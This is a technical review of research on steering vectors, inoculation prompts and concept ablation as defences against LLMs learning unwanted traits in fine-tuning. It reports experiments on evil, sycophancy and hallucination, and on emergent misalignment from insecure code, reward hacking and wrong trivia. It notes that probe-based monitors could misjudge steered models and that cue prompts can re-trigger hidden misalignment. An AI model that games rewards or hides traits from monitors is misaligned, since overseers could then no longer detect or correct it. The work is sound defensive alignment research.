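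Adding a vector doesn't always suppress the harmless trait along with the unwanted one. When capitals were the unwanted trait and Spanish the harmless one, a vector of strength 1 reduced the capitals score to 0.3 while the model still learned Spanish almost fully. Prompts blocked both traits at every setting tested. How selective prompts are also depends on seemingly minor training details. With answers translated into Spanish and put in capitals, the prompt "You always speak in Spanish" let through only 35% of the capitals when the loss covered every token in the conversation, but 92% when it covered only the answer. With Tan and colleagues' full recipe the figure was 98%, which reproduces their original finding.

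### The gradient changes sign

To see which way training pushes a model, Grant and colleagues took the direction in which a small change to each activation would lower the loss, and computed its cosine with the evil vector:

*C* = mean over tokens of cos(−∇*L*, *v*).

A positive *C* means that training pushes the model towards more of the trait, and a negative *C* means that it pushes towards less. Before any training, *C* at layer 20 was 0.0122 on 200 of the evil texts. With the vector added at strength 2, it was −0.0214. The inoculation prompts brought it close to zero, at 0.0023. These cosines are small, but training repeats the push over hundreds of updates. Adding the vector also flipped the sign in three other models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B), whereas a random vector of the same length left *C* positive in all three.

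An activation gradient shows only how activations would need to change to reduce the loss, whereas training changes them indirectly by updating the weights. To check whether the activations actually move as the gradient indicates, the researchers took a single gradient step on each of 100 evil texts and measured how the activations had moved after removing the vector. At layer 20, steering turned the movement away from the evil direction for every text.

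At most about 8% of the change that the evil vector causes in the gradient lies along the vector itself. The change is fairly concentrated, with one direction accounting for 65% of its squared size, but that direction has a cosine of only 0.254 with the evil vector. The change outside the evil vector lies along directions that nobody has labelled, so much of it could have unintended effects.

The weights adapted to the vector during training. With the vector, *C* shrank in magnitude from −0.0226 to −0.0040 (measured on 100 texts instead of 200). Without it, *C* rose from 0.0122 to 0.0308 on the same weights. The toy model of compensation predicts both changes, since the weights come to fit the data only in combination with the vector. If a developer later fine-tunes such a model on similar data without steering, the first updates will probably point more directly towards the trait than the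 original model's would have.

The trained models' activations are also consistent with this. Grant and colleagues measured how far fine-tuning had shifted each model's activations on the evil texts along the evil direction, with no vector or prompt present. Ordinary fine-tuning shifted them by +5.7 and fine-tuning with prompts by +2.2. Fine-tuning with the vector shifted them by −7.0, which means that model overshot and ended up lower along the evil direction than the original model.

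This same model's behaviour scored 33.3 for evil, against 0 for the original, even though its activations contained less of the evil direction. The model must therefore have learned at least some of the trait in a form that this direction doesn't capture. A monitor that probed for the evil vector might rate the steered model as safer than the original. However, the measurements come from training texts, and measurements from the model's own answers could differ.

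Optimism is a better test of overshoot than evil, because the original model scores 77.7 for optimism, while its evil score starts at zero and can't fall further. Fine-tuning on optimistic answers raised the optimism score to 88.7, and adding inoculation prompts kept it at 78.5. Adding the optimism vector instead lowered it to 67.5, about 10 points below the original model's score, even though every training example was optimistic.

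Steering also removed traits that a model already had. Grant and colleagues took the model that scored 91.7 for evil and trained it further on the same evil data. Compared with further training without a defence, steering lowered its score by 61 points at strength 2 and by 88 points at strength 9. At each strength, the reduction was within 3 points of the increase that steering had prevented in a fresh model. The final score therefore depends on the strength and hardly at all on the starting point, as the toy model predicts. Sets of one to ten prompts lowered this model's score by at most 1.6 points. Single prompts worked somewhat better on models with a weaker evil trait. They lowered one model's score from 34.3 to about 25, while steering at strength 2 lowered it to 2.1.

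### Protection keeps growing after the loss stops falling

One popular account of these methods is that they "explain away" the unwanted trait. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give it a mathematical form for training on rewards. The model that best balances reward against staying close to its starting point satisfies

log *π*\*(*y*|*x*) = log *π*₀(*y*|*x*) + (1/*β*) Σ log *cᵢ*(*x*, *y*) + *K*(*x*).

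Here *π*₀ is the original model's probability of giving answer *y* to prompt *x*, and *π*\* is the trained model's. Each *cᵢ* scores how strongly the answer expresses one concept that the training data reward. A larger *β* keeps the trained model closer to the original, and *K* doesn't depend on the answer. The formula assumes that the rewarded concepts are statistically independent. If a vector or prompt already makes evil answers more likely by as much as the evil term would, training doesn't push the weights to learn that term.

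Grant and colleagues tested the corresponding idea for ordinary next-token training. If a defence works by explaining the trait away, it should make evil answers easier to predict and so lower the loss on them. Inoculation prompts lowered the loss. Adding the vector lowered it only at small strengths, with a minimum near *ε* = 0.75, and raised it at larger ones.

As the formula for d*L*/d*ε* implies, the loss is lowest where the tokens' gradients along the vector sum to zero. Across 44 loss curves with different vectors, data and prompts, the summed gradient changed sign within 0.06 of the strength that minimised the loss. *C* indicates this point only roughly, partly because it counts every token equally, while tokens with large gradients dominate the slope of the loss curve. For the evil vector, *C* reached zero at a strength of about 0.56.

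In the toy model, the strength with the lowest loss is also the ideal one, because the vector alone fits the data and the weights don't change. In the experiment with capitals, however, the model still scored 81.9 for evil at strength 0.5 and 61.1 at strength 1, so it must have learned most of the trait at the strength that minimised the loss. A net push of zero along one direction doesn't prevent learning along others. Protection kept improving at higher strengths, where training pushed against the evil direction. A developer therefore can't find a good strength by minimising the training loss, and overshoot becomes likely at the strengths that protect well.

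Qwen2.5-14B allows a clean comparison because steering and prompts protected it about equally, with evil scores of 62.5 and 64.1, against 92.6 without a defence. The prompts lowered the initial loss by 0.63, which makes the correct token about 1.9 times as probable on (geometric) average. The vector raised the loss by 0.39, which makes the correct token about a third less probable. In Llama-3.1-8B, the chosen steering strength of 6 raised the loss by 3.7, which divides the correct token's probability by about 40, and the model still had an evil score of 55.8.

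Steering can protect a model without raising the loss above its unsteered value. In Qwen3-4B, a steering strength of 2 lowered the loss by 0.11 and cut the evil score from 90.4 to 42.2. This strength was also past the point where the gradient changed sign, so the sign change may matter more than whether the loss is above or below its unsteered value. Grant and colleagues caution that the loss and gradient results could be two summaries of the same signal.

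Evidence that a prompt has a side effect doesn't establish that the matching vector has it too. In one experiment, researchers measured the average shift that inoculation prompts cause in the activations at each layer, then added these shifts as vectors at all 28 layers during training. The resulting model scored 13.0 for evil, compared with 31.6 for the model trained with the prompts. But the gradients under the vectors were less similar to the gradients under the prompts (average cosine 0.43) than ordinary, undefended gradients were (0.67). Adding the shifts at every layer may compound them, so a better imitation might exist.

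### Forcing the gradient

The change of sign that accompanies protection may not cause it, so Grant and colleagues altered the gradient directly. Let *s* be the component of −∇*L* along the evil direction at one token. During training, they replaced *s* with −|*s*|, which always pushes away from the trait, with |*s*|, which always pushes towards it, or with 0. They did this at all 28 layers for one pass through the evil data and left the rest of the gradient unchanged.

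| Defence | Gradient unchanged | Forced away from evil | Forced towards evil | Evil component removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0 | 0.5 | 96.1 | 89.6 |
| Vector, strength 2 | 23.6 | 0.4 | 91.5 | 43.2 |
| Three prompts | 1.2 | 0.1 | 90.7 | 1.1 |

Forcing the gradient away from the evil direction prevented the trait almost entirely, while doing the same with a random direction made almost no difference to the undefended model. The sign of the gradient's component along the evil direction can therefore determine whether a model learns the trait.

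Removing the component did not protect the undefended model, which scored 89.6. According to Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, this kind of projection eventually fails because the model finds another way to express the concept. Here it failed within a single pass through the data. The prompts protected just as well with the component removed, so they evidently don't work by cancelling it.

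Removing the component from the gradient raised the steered model's evil score from 23.6 to 43.2. That is still 46 points below the undefended model under the same manipulation, compared with a gap of 66 points when the gradient was left unchanged, so roughly 70% of the protection remained without the component. The change of sign is one part of how steering protects a model, but most of the mechanism remains unexplained.

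When the researchers forced the gradient towards evil while training on ordinary, helpful answers, the undefended model reached an evil score of 97.7. The highest score was 1.0 when the vector was present during training and 73.6 when prompts were used instead. A persistent push along one direction can produce the trait without any bad examples in the training data. The undefended model also scored only 47.5 out of 100 for coherence, compared with around 90 for normally trained models.

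When forcing away from evil went on for longer, over three passes, the training loss fell to 2.03 and then climbed to 7.61, by which time the model produced only strings of disconnected words. Forcing removes the cancellation that normally keeps training stable. If one token pushes towards evil by 3 and another away by 2, the ordinary sum is +1. When both are forced away from evil, they contribute −3 and −2, which sum to −5. This happens at every step, however far the activations have already moved. Their position along the evil direction went from −22.8 to −860, whereas under ordinary steering at strength 2 it settled at about −30.

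Ordinary steering is stable at lower strengths because the push weakens as the weights compensate, but at strengths of 100 and more it caused the same collapse. All of the collapsed models had evil scores of 0.3 or less, so a developer who measured only the unwanted trait would have considered them a success.

### Where the gradient test works and where it misleads

Measuring *C* takes one forward and backward pass over a few hundred texts, so using it to screen vectors before training would take little compute. It did predict that the evil vector protects against learning sycophancy much better than the sycophancy vector protects against learning evil. At strength 5, the evil vector pushed the gradient strongly away from both traits, with *C* reaching −0.037 or lower for each. The sycophancy vector reached −0.044 for sycophancy but no lower than −0.003 for evil.

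The two vectors kept their original lengths in these runs, which may explain part of the difference. But when the researchers rescaled the sycophancy vector to the length of the evil one, it still barely protected against evil, so length isn't the whole explanation. Suppressing sycophancy as a by-product is welcome, but the method could also suppress traits that developers want to keep.

Adding the trait vector failed most clearly for hallucination. Grant and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on answers with invented facts, which raised its hallucination score from 20.4 to 99.3. Even at strength 9, the hallucination vector reduced the score only to 86.0, while two prompts reduced it to 60.7. The gradient test had looked favourable, because *C* changed sign at a strength of about 1.1 and its total shift at strength 9 was the second largest among the seven traits at their chosen settings.

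In Qwen3-4B, the gradient already pointed away from the hallucination vector before any steering, so the vector had no push towards the trait to reverse. At strength 3, the trained model scored 98.5, compared with 99.2 without a defence. Perhaps the extracted vector isn't the direction along which training on such data makes a model invent facts. Qwen3-4B's first "evil" vector had earlier given no protection. The model had refused to play an evil assistant in all 1,000 of its extraction answers, so that vector mostly separated refusals from normal answers. A vector computed from the same model's activations on another model's evil answers did protect it.

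Trying the vector on a finished model is also an imperfect check. A pirate-speech vector didn't make Qwen3-4B talk like a pirate at strength 3, but adding it at the same strength during training cut the learned trait from 95.2 to 2.5. In Qwen2.5-7B, steering completely blocked the Spanish trait even though *C* was still slightly positive at the chosen strength. A favourable gradient is neither necessary nor sufficient for protection, so developers still have to train the model and test it.

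### How far the results reach

The scores also depend on the system prompt. The researchers trained and tested their models under "You are an LLM chatbot." When they switched to Qwen's default system prompt for testing, the steered model's evil score fell from 33.3 to 4.8, and the prompt-trained model's fell to 1.2. The undefended model's score fell by only 6.7 points. The evil behaviour that remained despite these defences therefore depended largely on the system prompt used in training.

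This partly agrees with *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, which found that even arbitrary training prompts can stop a trait from appearing in other contexts. But in the main comparison, where the system prompt stayed the same, arbitrary cues such as neutral instructions and irrelevant facts left at least 92% of the evil trait in place under every training recipe that Grant and colleagues tried. Context seems to explain much of what happens to the remaining trait, but not the initial protection.

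The detailed evidence, including the forced-gradient experiments, covers only the evil trait in Qwen2.5-7B. The main measurements cover six traits and four models in all, but the largest model has only 14 billion parameters. All the defended models were trained with low-rank adapters. Full fine-tuning can change the weights in more ways, so it might compensate for a vector more completely or produce the trait by another mechanism. The error margins mostly reflect variation between answers from a single trained model, so they don't measure how much the results would vary between training runs.

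The training data are also unusually uniform. Qwen2.5-7B wrote the evil answers under evil prompts, and the researchers who built the dataset kept the most extreme ones. In the toy model, mixing good and bad answers leads to more overshoot than using uniformly bad ones, so we can't tell from this study how much overshoot to expect in practice.

Some of the authors work at Goodfire, which is developing methods for steering training and lists preventative steering as one of its inspirations. They have a commercial interest in these methods, but they published their code and data and reported in detail the failures on hallucination and the loss of harmless learning.

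## Fine-tuning experiments with an added vector

Gradients and losses show how a steering vector affects training, but they don't reveal every change in the finished model's behaviour. Several groups have therefore tested steered models for side effects on what the models learned and on behaviour that nobody meant to change.

### What the model fails to learn

The group that introduced preventative steering ran a follow-up test in which the wanted lesson and the unwanted trait are hard to separate. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, rephrasing each as 20 short conversations. The model gives a low probability both to true statements that are new to it and to invented ones, so training it to state new facts may also make it more likely to invent facts.

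Before training, the model answered about 6% of questions on these facts correctly, because some could be inferred from earlier events. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 93% but also increased hallucination. The researchers then found the strength at which each steering method returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20 out of 100. Preventative steering at all layers did this at a strength of 1.25, with 79% accuracy on the new facts. Steering the ordinarily fine-tuned model at inference time required a strength of 2, and accuracy fell to 37%. Preventative steering therefore kept 84% of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning, while inference-time steering kept 36%.

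The 14 points may be missing because the weights never stored those facts, or because they stored them but the model became less likely to state anything it gives a low probability. Asking the questions again with the vector in place would help distinguish these explanations. The success against hallucination is a little surprising, since the hallucination vector that Grant and colleagues tested gave hardly any protection. They steered a single layer and trained on invented facts, and either difference could explain the contrast.

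Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, tested more directly whether a model can still learn the task in the training data when steering is applied. They fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on insecure code and on subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice while adding the evil vector at strength 5. They then used general questions to measure emergent misalignment, and held-out questions from the training domain to check whether the model had learned what the examples taught. The table gives the percentage of answers that a second model judged both misaligned and coherent.

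| Model and training data | General questions, no defence | General questions, steered | Training domain, no defence | Training domain, steered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, insecure code | 4.0 | 0.1 | 51.6 | 51.3 |
| 7B, legal advice | 25.3 | 1.0 | 22.7 | 3.9 |
| 7B, medical advice | 19.8 | 0.2 | 51.7 | 29.7 |
| 7B, security advice | 26.3 | 1.8 | 16.8 | 6.2 |
| 32B, insecure code | 4.2 | 0.0 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
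| 32B, legal advice | 40.8 | 0.6 | 31.3 | 0.9 |
| 32B, medical advice | 35.4 | 0.4 | 64.3 | 3.2 |
| 32B, security advice | 40.8 | 1.2 | 25.3 | 2.1 |

Kaczér and colleagues use harmful medical advice as a stand-in for narrow behaviour that a company offering fine-tuning might want to allow its customers. Few developers would want a model to learn the advice itself, but how much of it the model learns indicates how selective the vector is. Steering was selective for insecure code, but the 32B model learned almost none of the harmful advice. Harmful advice probably has more in common with the evil direction than vulnerable code does.

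Emergent misalignment can be prevented without this loss. Kaczér and colleagues also mixed in 5% ordinary examples, chosen because misaligned models predict them much worse than the original model does. In the 7B model, this kept general misalignment below 1.5% and left narrow learning intact, but in the 32B model up to 7.9% of general answers were still misaligned. Mixing good data with bad can also leave misbehaviour that returns when a cue is present, so this method isn't clearly safer.

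After training on insecure code with steering at strength 1, the 7B model gave incoherent answers to 55% of the general questions, compared with 19% without steering, 18% at strength 2, 26% at strength 3 and 3% at strength 5. Each figure comes from a single training run, so part of this pattern may be noise. The misalignment rate at strength 1 was only 0.7%, but this offers little reassurance because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned under this scoring. On the advice data, every strength reduced incoherence.

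### Changes that nobody asked for

The group behind the facts experiment also steered during training on data that teach no unwanted trait. One dataset contained correct medical answers, and another contained medical answers that the model had written itself. The second gives the cleaner test. If the answers *y* are random samples from the model's own distribution *π*, the average gradient at the start of training is zero, because

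Σ *π*(*y*) ∇log *π*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *π*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0.

Apart from sampling noise, ordinary training on such data leaves the model where it is. Any systematic change must therefore come from the vector.

The model's evil score was already about zero and stayed there. Its sycophancy and hallucination scores fell from above zero to about zero on both datasets when the researchers added the corresponding vector during training. The toy model of compensation predicts these results for harmless data.

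Whether the change is an improvement depends on what replaced the old behaviour. A hallucination score near zero is good if the model now admits ignorance instead of inventing answers, but bad if it also declines questions it could have answered. Similarly, a model can avoid sycophancy by correcting users' mistakes or by contradicting users who are right. The trait scores don't distinguish these cases. Either way, a developer who steers as a precaution on clean data will get a model that behaves differently from one trained without steering.

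The researchers checked for wider damage with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on school, university and professional subjects, and accuracy barely changed. In a smaller check with the evil vector at strength 3, the steered model scored 72.3% on MMLU after training on correct medical answers, compared with 72.4% for the original model and 68.8% for a model trained without steering. Both trained models made medical mistakes in 4% of their answers, down from 12%, so in this case steering did not reduce general knowledge or stop the model from learning from the medical answers.

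MMLU is a multiple-choice test, so it would not show whether a model had become evasive, blunt or needlessly doubtful in open-ended conversation, or had lost some of what it had just learned. In the facts experiment, for example, preventative steering left MMLU accuracy intact, but accuracy on the new facts fell by 14 points.

Off-target changes can also be improvements. Kaczér and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, and added the evil vector though the data was unrelated to evil. The share of exactly correct answers, averaged over five training runs, rose with each increase in strength, from 40.7% to 48.9% at strength 5. The researchers don't know why, but suggest that the vector might reduce overfitting. Steering made little consistent difference on another harmless task, arithmetic with the meanings of the operators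 swapped. A developer could not have predicted from these results whether an evil vector would help or hurt the learning of an unrelated skill.

### Putting the prompt or the vector back

Another team trained models with either preventative steering or inoculation prompting, then looked for behaviour that returned in response to a cue. They averaged each of their main results over three training runs.

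Their clearest evidence concerns behaviours that are frequent and easy to count. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct on mathematics solutions, half in Spanish and half in French, while trying to prevent it from learning Spanish. Adding a Spanish vector during training left less Spanish in the model's answers than the best of six inoculation set-ups. Restoring the inoculation prompt for testing brought back more Spanish in the prompt-trained models than in the steered ones.

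A second setting used Gemma 2B and problems about greatest common divisors. In training, the user always proposed a correct answer, and the model agreed before working through the solution. This could teach the model to agree with wrong answers too. Steering with a vector extracted from similar problems almost eliminated this sycophancy without reducing mathematical accuracy. When the old prompt was used again, less sycophancy returned after steering than after inoculation prompting. A vector extracted from other kinds of prompt reduced sycophancy less than inoculation prompting did, so the result depends on having a vector that suits the data.

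Restoring the inoculation prompt, however, recreates the training conditions only for the prompt-trained model, because the steered model was not trained with that prompt. The equivalent test for a steered model is to restore the vector. The team did this in two settings that normally produce emergent misalignment. They had trained Qwen3-32B on 6,000 trivia questions with deliberately wrong answers, and Mistral-Small on about 1,000 examples of reward hacking, which means exploiting the way a task is scored instead of doing it properly.

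Models trained with either defence showed no measurable misalignment in these two settings once the vector or prompt was removed. Adding the vector back caused little misalignment in the steered models. But in the trivia setting it also caused little in the original and undefended models, so it was a weak cue there. The old inoculation prompt caused less misalignment in the steered trivia model than in the prompt-trained one. In the reward-hacking setting, the two models were about equally misaligned under that prompt, and the prompt-trained model was less misaligned than the undefended one.

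A reader objected that these results can't support such fine comparisons. The undefended models gave misaligned answers only 2.6% of the time in the trivia setting and 1.4% in the reward-hacking setting, on a test of eight questions. Sampling more answers to each question reduces noise but doesn't make the eight questions representative. If all the misaligned answers in the trivia setting came from one question, the model would have misbehaved on that question 21% of the time and never on the others, and a defence that corrected only its answers to that question would appear to remove all the misalignment. Jan Betley's group also found more than three times as much misalignment on these eight questions as on questions they had chosen in advance.

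The same reader pointed out that training can change how well a model follows instructions or how often it refuses harmful requests. Either change could make a restored prompt look less effective even if the model had kept the behaviour. The objection is sound for the two misalignment settings. It matters less for the language experiments, where the behaviour was common and the language of an answer is easy to check. Steering probably leaves less behaviour tied to a prompt than inoculation prompting does, but the good evidence for this comes from harmless traits and a small model's sycophancy.

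Tests that restore the training prompt also need to include prompts with different wording. In one experiment, a researcher trained a model on harmful examples with the sentence "Iceland has no mosquitoes at all." in the prompt. Four other sentences that were not in the training data then triggered misaligned answers just as strongly, although the model had given no misaligned answers to any of them before this training. The nearest equivalent for steering would be to search for ordinary prompts that push a steered model's activations along the vector added during training.

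### Subtracting a vector strengthens the trait

In the toy model, the weights end at *t* − *ε*, so a negative strength should leave a model with more of the trait than the data alone would produce. The same team tested this by subtracting vectors during training. When they trained Mistral-Small on Spanish, French and German solutions, subtracting the Spanish vector sharply increased how much Spanish it used in its answers after training. Subtracting a sycophancy vector made Gemma 2B more sycophantic, and subtracting the evil vector increased misalignment in the reward-hacking setting.

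In the trivia setting, however, the evil vector did not raise the misalignment rate. Adding the vector had coincided with a fall from 2.6% to zero there, so the vector may not match what those data teach, or the test may be too coarse.

Training with a prompt that told the model never to speak Spanish reduced its use of Spanish instead of increasing it, perhaps because the prompt still mentions the language. Vectors combined more predictably than prompts. Suppressing only Spanish left the model using French more than German, an unintended change. Subtracting a tenth of the German vector at the same time made its use of the two languages nearly equal.

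Subtracting the evil vector at inference time is the natural way to make a model less evil. A developer who did the same during training could make the model more evil, and might not notice while still subtracting the vector.

### Preference training

All the experiments so far trained models to imitate fixed answers. Developers usually then train models on preferences, often with direct preference optimisation (DPO). Each example contains a preferred answer and a rejected one, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second.

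Unwanted traits are harder to locate in such data. Fel and colleagues studied OLMo 3, an open model that becomes markedly more sycophantic during DPO. They measured this by asking it multiple-choice questions, telling it that its answer was wrong, and counting how often it abandoned that answer. A language model used to check the training data flagged sycophancy in less than 1% of the replies, and more often in rejected replies than in preferred ones.

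A likely explanation is that DPO trains the model on the difference between two sources of answers. Most of the preferred answers came from Qwen3-32B, which is more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B, the source of most of the rejected ones. The preferred answers could reflect that difference even if no single answer is recognisably sycophantic.

Filtering the data, penalising sycophancy in the reward and inoculation prompting did no better than lowering the learning rate. They reduced sycophancy only by losing a corresponding share of what DPO was meant to teach. Preventative steering with a sycophancy vector did better on the 7B model, though Fel and colleagues call its results "moderate". Their own method, which penalises the model when its preference between answers depends on the sycophancy direction, came closest to keeping the benefits of DPO without the added sycophancy.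 The successful results they report at 13 and 32 billion parameters are for this penalty, not for steering.

Fel and colleagues suspect that the weaker methods need examples in which the trait is visible, whereas steering changes the direction of the gradient on every example. If so, steering has an advantage when developers know which trait to expect but can't find its source. However, the measure of sycophancy is narrow, because a model that never changes its answer when a user objects gets a perfect score, even if that answer was wrong.

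Bhalla and colleagues also steered models during DPO, with more mixed results. In a controlled test, they altered 5% of the training prompts to teach Llama-3.1-8B an artificial trait, such as bringing goblins into its answers. Steering, inoculation prompting and a penalty in the reward all greatly reduced the five traits they tried. They then targeted formatting habits that the model picked up from an unmodified dataset, one at a time. Most versions of the methods also reduced habits they weren't aimed at. A program can count bold text, tables and emojis exactly, so measuring this off-target change doesn't depend on another model's judgement.

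The same dataset made models more willing to comply with harmful requests. Bhalla and colleagues tried to counter this in four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters by using a refusal vector to steer the activations on the preferred answers, but the method worked poorly. To find out why, they applied the vector to the trained models at different strengths and found that training had weakened its effect on refusal rates. A new vector extracted after training restored part of the effect, which suggests that the refusal direction had moved, but it was still less effective than the original vector had been before training.

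This is consistent with later layers learning to give less weight to an added vector. Bhalla and colleagues write that the model may have "an incentive to fight the intervention", though gradient descent alone would explain the result. They steered on the rejected answers instead, which worked better and damaged the refusal direction less. A developer who plans to use the same vector to control the finished model should therefore retest its effect after training.

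### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from answers it writes itself, so a vector that makes those answers worse also makes the training data worse. This can't happen when the answers are fixed in advance.

Kaczér and colleagues tested this with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school mathematics. They used GRPO, an algorithm that samples several answers to each question (four here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The training itself did not encourage evil behaviour, so the experiment measured only the side effects of steering. They averaged the results over three training runs and measured accuracy on 100 new problems.

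| Training | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66.3% |
| GRPO | 90.7% |
| GRPO with an evil inoculation prompt | 91.0% |
| GRPO with the evil vector, strength 1 | 66.0% |
| GRPO with the evil vector, strength 5 | 38.3% |

At strength 1 the model gained nothing from training, and at strength 5 it ended far below its starting level. During training its accuracy was 0% at the lower strength and 10.7% at the higher one. An algorithm that learns by comparing answers with each other learns little when accuracy is this low. A group of four answers contains both right and wrong ones about 80% of the time if each answer has a 66% chance of being right, but only 8% of the time if the chance is 2%. In the remaining groups the answers are all right or all wrong, so the algorithm can't compare them on correctness. The reward also included points for format, so the weights could still change in ways that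 didn't help with mathematics.

The results varied between training runs, with standard deviations of about 10 points for both steered models. The comparison didn't include a random vector of the same length, so the damage may come from any large disturbance to a small model's activations rather than from the evil direction in particular. The inoculation prompt also asked for evil and did no harm, which fits that explanation but doesn't prove it.

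A developer could leave the vector out while the model writes its answers and add it only when computing the update. The answers would then be as good as the unsteered model's. But their distribution would differ from that of the steered model being updated, and GRPO would have to correct for the mismatch, which becomes harder as the vector gets stronger.

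## Fine-tuning experiments that block a concept

The results of adding a vector depend heavily on the steering strength. Concept ablation doesn't require choosing a strength, because the projection removes the whole component along a direction. Ablation works only if researchers find the directions that training would otherwise use and the model doesn't learn the concept another way.

### Finding directions and removing them

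kh4dien and colleagues looked for directions using only text that a developer would have anyway, namely the fine-tuning data and the fine-tuned model's answers to generic chat prompts. They didn't use the questions on which they would later test for misalignment, because they designed the method for developers who don't have examples of the problem.

They found candidate directions in two ways. The first was principal component analysis of the changes that ordinary fine-tuning makes to the activations. This gives a list of perpendicular directions, in decreasing order of how much the changes vary along each.

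The second way uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few directions in a dictionary of thousands. Many of these directions, called latents, respond to a recognisable subject. There were too many latents to inspect them all, so the researchers ranked them by several methods and inspected only the top ones.

Neither calculation shows whether a direction is harmful, so people chose among the candidate directions by reading the passages with the most extreme values on each one.

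Fine-tuning then starts again from the original model, and the software projects out the chosen directions, which form the columns of *Q*. If *h* is an activation before the projection and *h′* the same activation after it, the gradient that reaches *h* is

∂*L*/∂*h* = (*I* − *QQ*ᵀ) ∂*L*/∂*h′*,

where *I* is the identity matrix. The backward pass therefore loses the same directions as the forward pass.

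### Insecure code without the malice

The main test used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and Mistral-Small-24B-Instruct. Ablating the chosen principal components cut the rate of misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen and 6 in Mistral. Ablating sparse autoencoder latents also reduced the rate, but by less.

The factor of 18 warrants some caution because the introduction to the same post gives a tenfold reduction. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues, 2026) lists a rate of 0.5% for a 32B coding model with ablated principal components and 4.0% for an undefended model, a factor of 8. At rates this low, a few answers make a large difference to the factor, because 0.5% of 800 answers is only four.

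The ablated model still wrote vulnerable code in 84.8% of cases. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues report 93.9% for the undefended model and 39.9% for the original one, so about 83% of the increase from fine-tuning seems to have remained after ablation.

To test whether ablation reduces misalignment simply by slowing learning, kh4dien and colleagues trained other models on fewer examples of insecure code. The ablated models were much less misaligned than these models at the same level of code vulnerability. Ablating random components and latents, or the highest-ranked ones regardless of their meaning, reduced misalignment less than ablating the directions people had picked. The protection therefore depends on which directions the projection removes, and human judgement improved on the automatic ranking.

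For emergent misalignment, the researchers expect that adding examples of good behaviour to the training data would probably work better than ablation. They propose ablation for cases where developers can't obtain such examples.

### Misleading cues in multiple-choice questions

kh4dien and colleagues also tested concept ablation on data in which a misleading cue agrees with the right answer every time. In one task, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, and the right pronoun always matched a correlation between gender and profession. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different subjects, such as sports and sentiment, and the model had to learn to answer one and ignore the other. The test sets reversed the correlation, so a model that relied entirely on the cue would score 0% instead of the 50% expected from guessing between two options.

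After ordinary fine-tuning, the models generalised wrongly on the pronoun task and on most pairs of subjects. Ablation raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100% in some cases, and sparse autoencoders worked better than principal components on these tasks. Ablation failed when the model had to distinguish a question about subject-verb agreement from one about pronouns. The researchers struggled to isolate directions for two such closely related grammatical concepts.

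Choosing the directions by hand also takes a lot of work, and kh4dien and colleagues found that automated labels were less reliable than people. More recent evidence from medical images is encouraging. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Fel and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 judge which latents responded to misleading cues in chest X-rays, and built directions from its judgements. Ordinary training reached 33.3% accuracy on its worst patient group and training on balanced data reached 56.0%, which several of their methods matched or exceeded. However, the test set had only 25 patients per group, and the researchers froze the image encoder, so training could not change how it represented the cue.

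Even a perfect projection rules out only one way of generalising. kh4dien and colleagues warn that the model might still learn a different unwanted generalisation that nobody anticipated. Their test for misalignment would not necessarily detect it.

### Why adding and removing a direction can both protect

Chen and colleagues, who introduced preventative steering, suggested why ablation might have a similar effect. Ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, which isn't a neutral value. If a model's activations normally lie at −5 along the evil direction, setting them to 0 is the same as adding 5. In one of Grant and colleagues' experiments the activations started at about −23, so ablating that direction would have pushed them strongly towards evil. Concept ablation might therefore be a form of preventative steering.

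But ablation also blocks part of the gradient, while adding a fixed vector doesn't. Casademunt later separated the effect of changing the activations from the effect of blocking the gradient, using the same two language models. One variant subtracted the projection from the activations but let the full gradient through, as if the subtracted amount were a fixed vector. The other left the activations unchanged and filtered only the gradient.

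| What the projection changes | Misalignment in one model | Misalignment in the other |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Activations and gradient | Large reduction | Large reduction |
| Activations only | Slightly smaller reduction | No reduction |
| Gradient only | Did not work | Most of the full reduction |

A reader predicted that ablation was moving the activations towards misalignment in the first model and away from it, or at right angles to it, in the second. Casademunt then tried steering with a constant vector based on the average projection over the training data. A vector pointing the same way as the average shift from ablation protected the first model against misalignment, while a vector pointing the opposite way protected the second. Both vectors had to be about three to five times as long as the average projection to recover most of the effect. These results agree with the prediction,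 although Casademunt didn't directly test whether the vectors make a finished model more or less misaligned.

The same procedure can therefore protect one model by steering it towards the trait and another by blocking the gradient. Casademunt was unsure why filtering the gradient worked in only one of the models. In the first model, training may have been able to use other misaligned directions or strengthen the later layers' response to the blocked ones. The second model may have had no alternative that was easier to learn than the narrow task.

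Adding a direction should affect misleading cues quite differently from removing it. Suppose activations lie at −1 or +1 along a gender direction, depending on the sentence. Adding 2 moves them to 1 and 3, so the difference between them is still available to later layers. Projecting out the direction moves both to 0, which removes the difference. Casademunt therefore suggests ablation where the model shouldn't use information along an axis at all, and preventative steering where a trait like malice would greatly help the model fit the data.

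Fel and colleagues compare adding a vector *v* with projecting it out, using a linear output, *w*·*z* + *b*, where *z* is the activation. Adding *τv* to every activation changes the output by a constant, *τ*(*w*·*v*). Training can cancel that constant by adjusting *b*, so the best *w* is unchanged and can still rely on *v*. A projection instead removes *w*·*v* from the output, at least until the developer switches it off.

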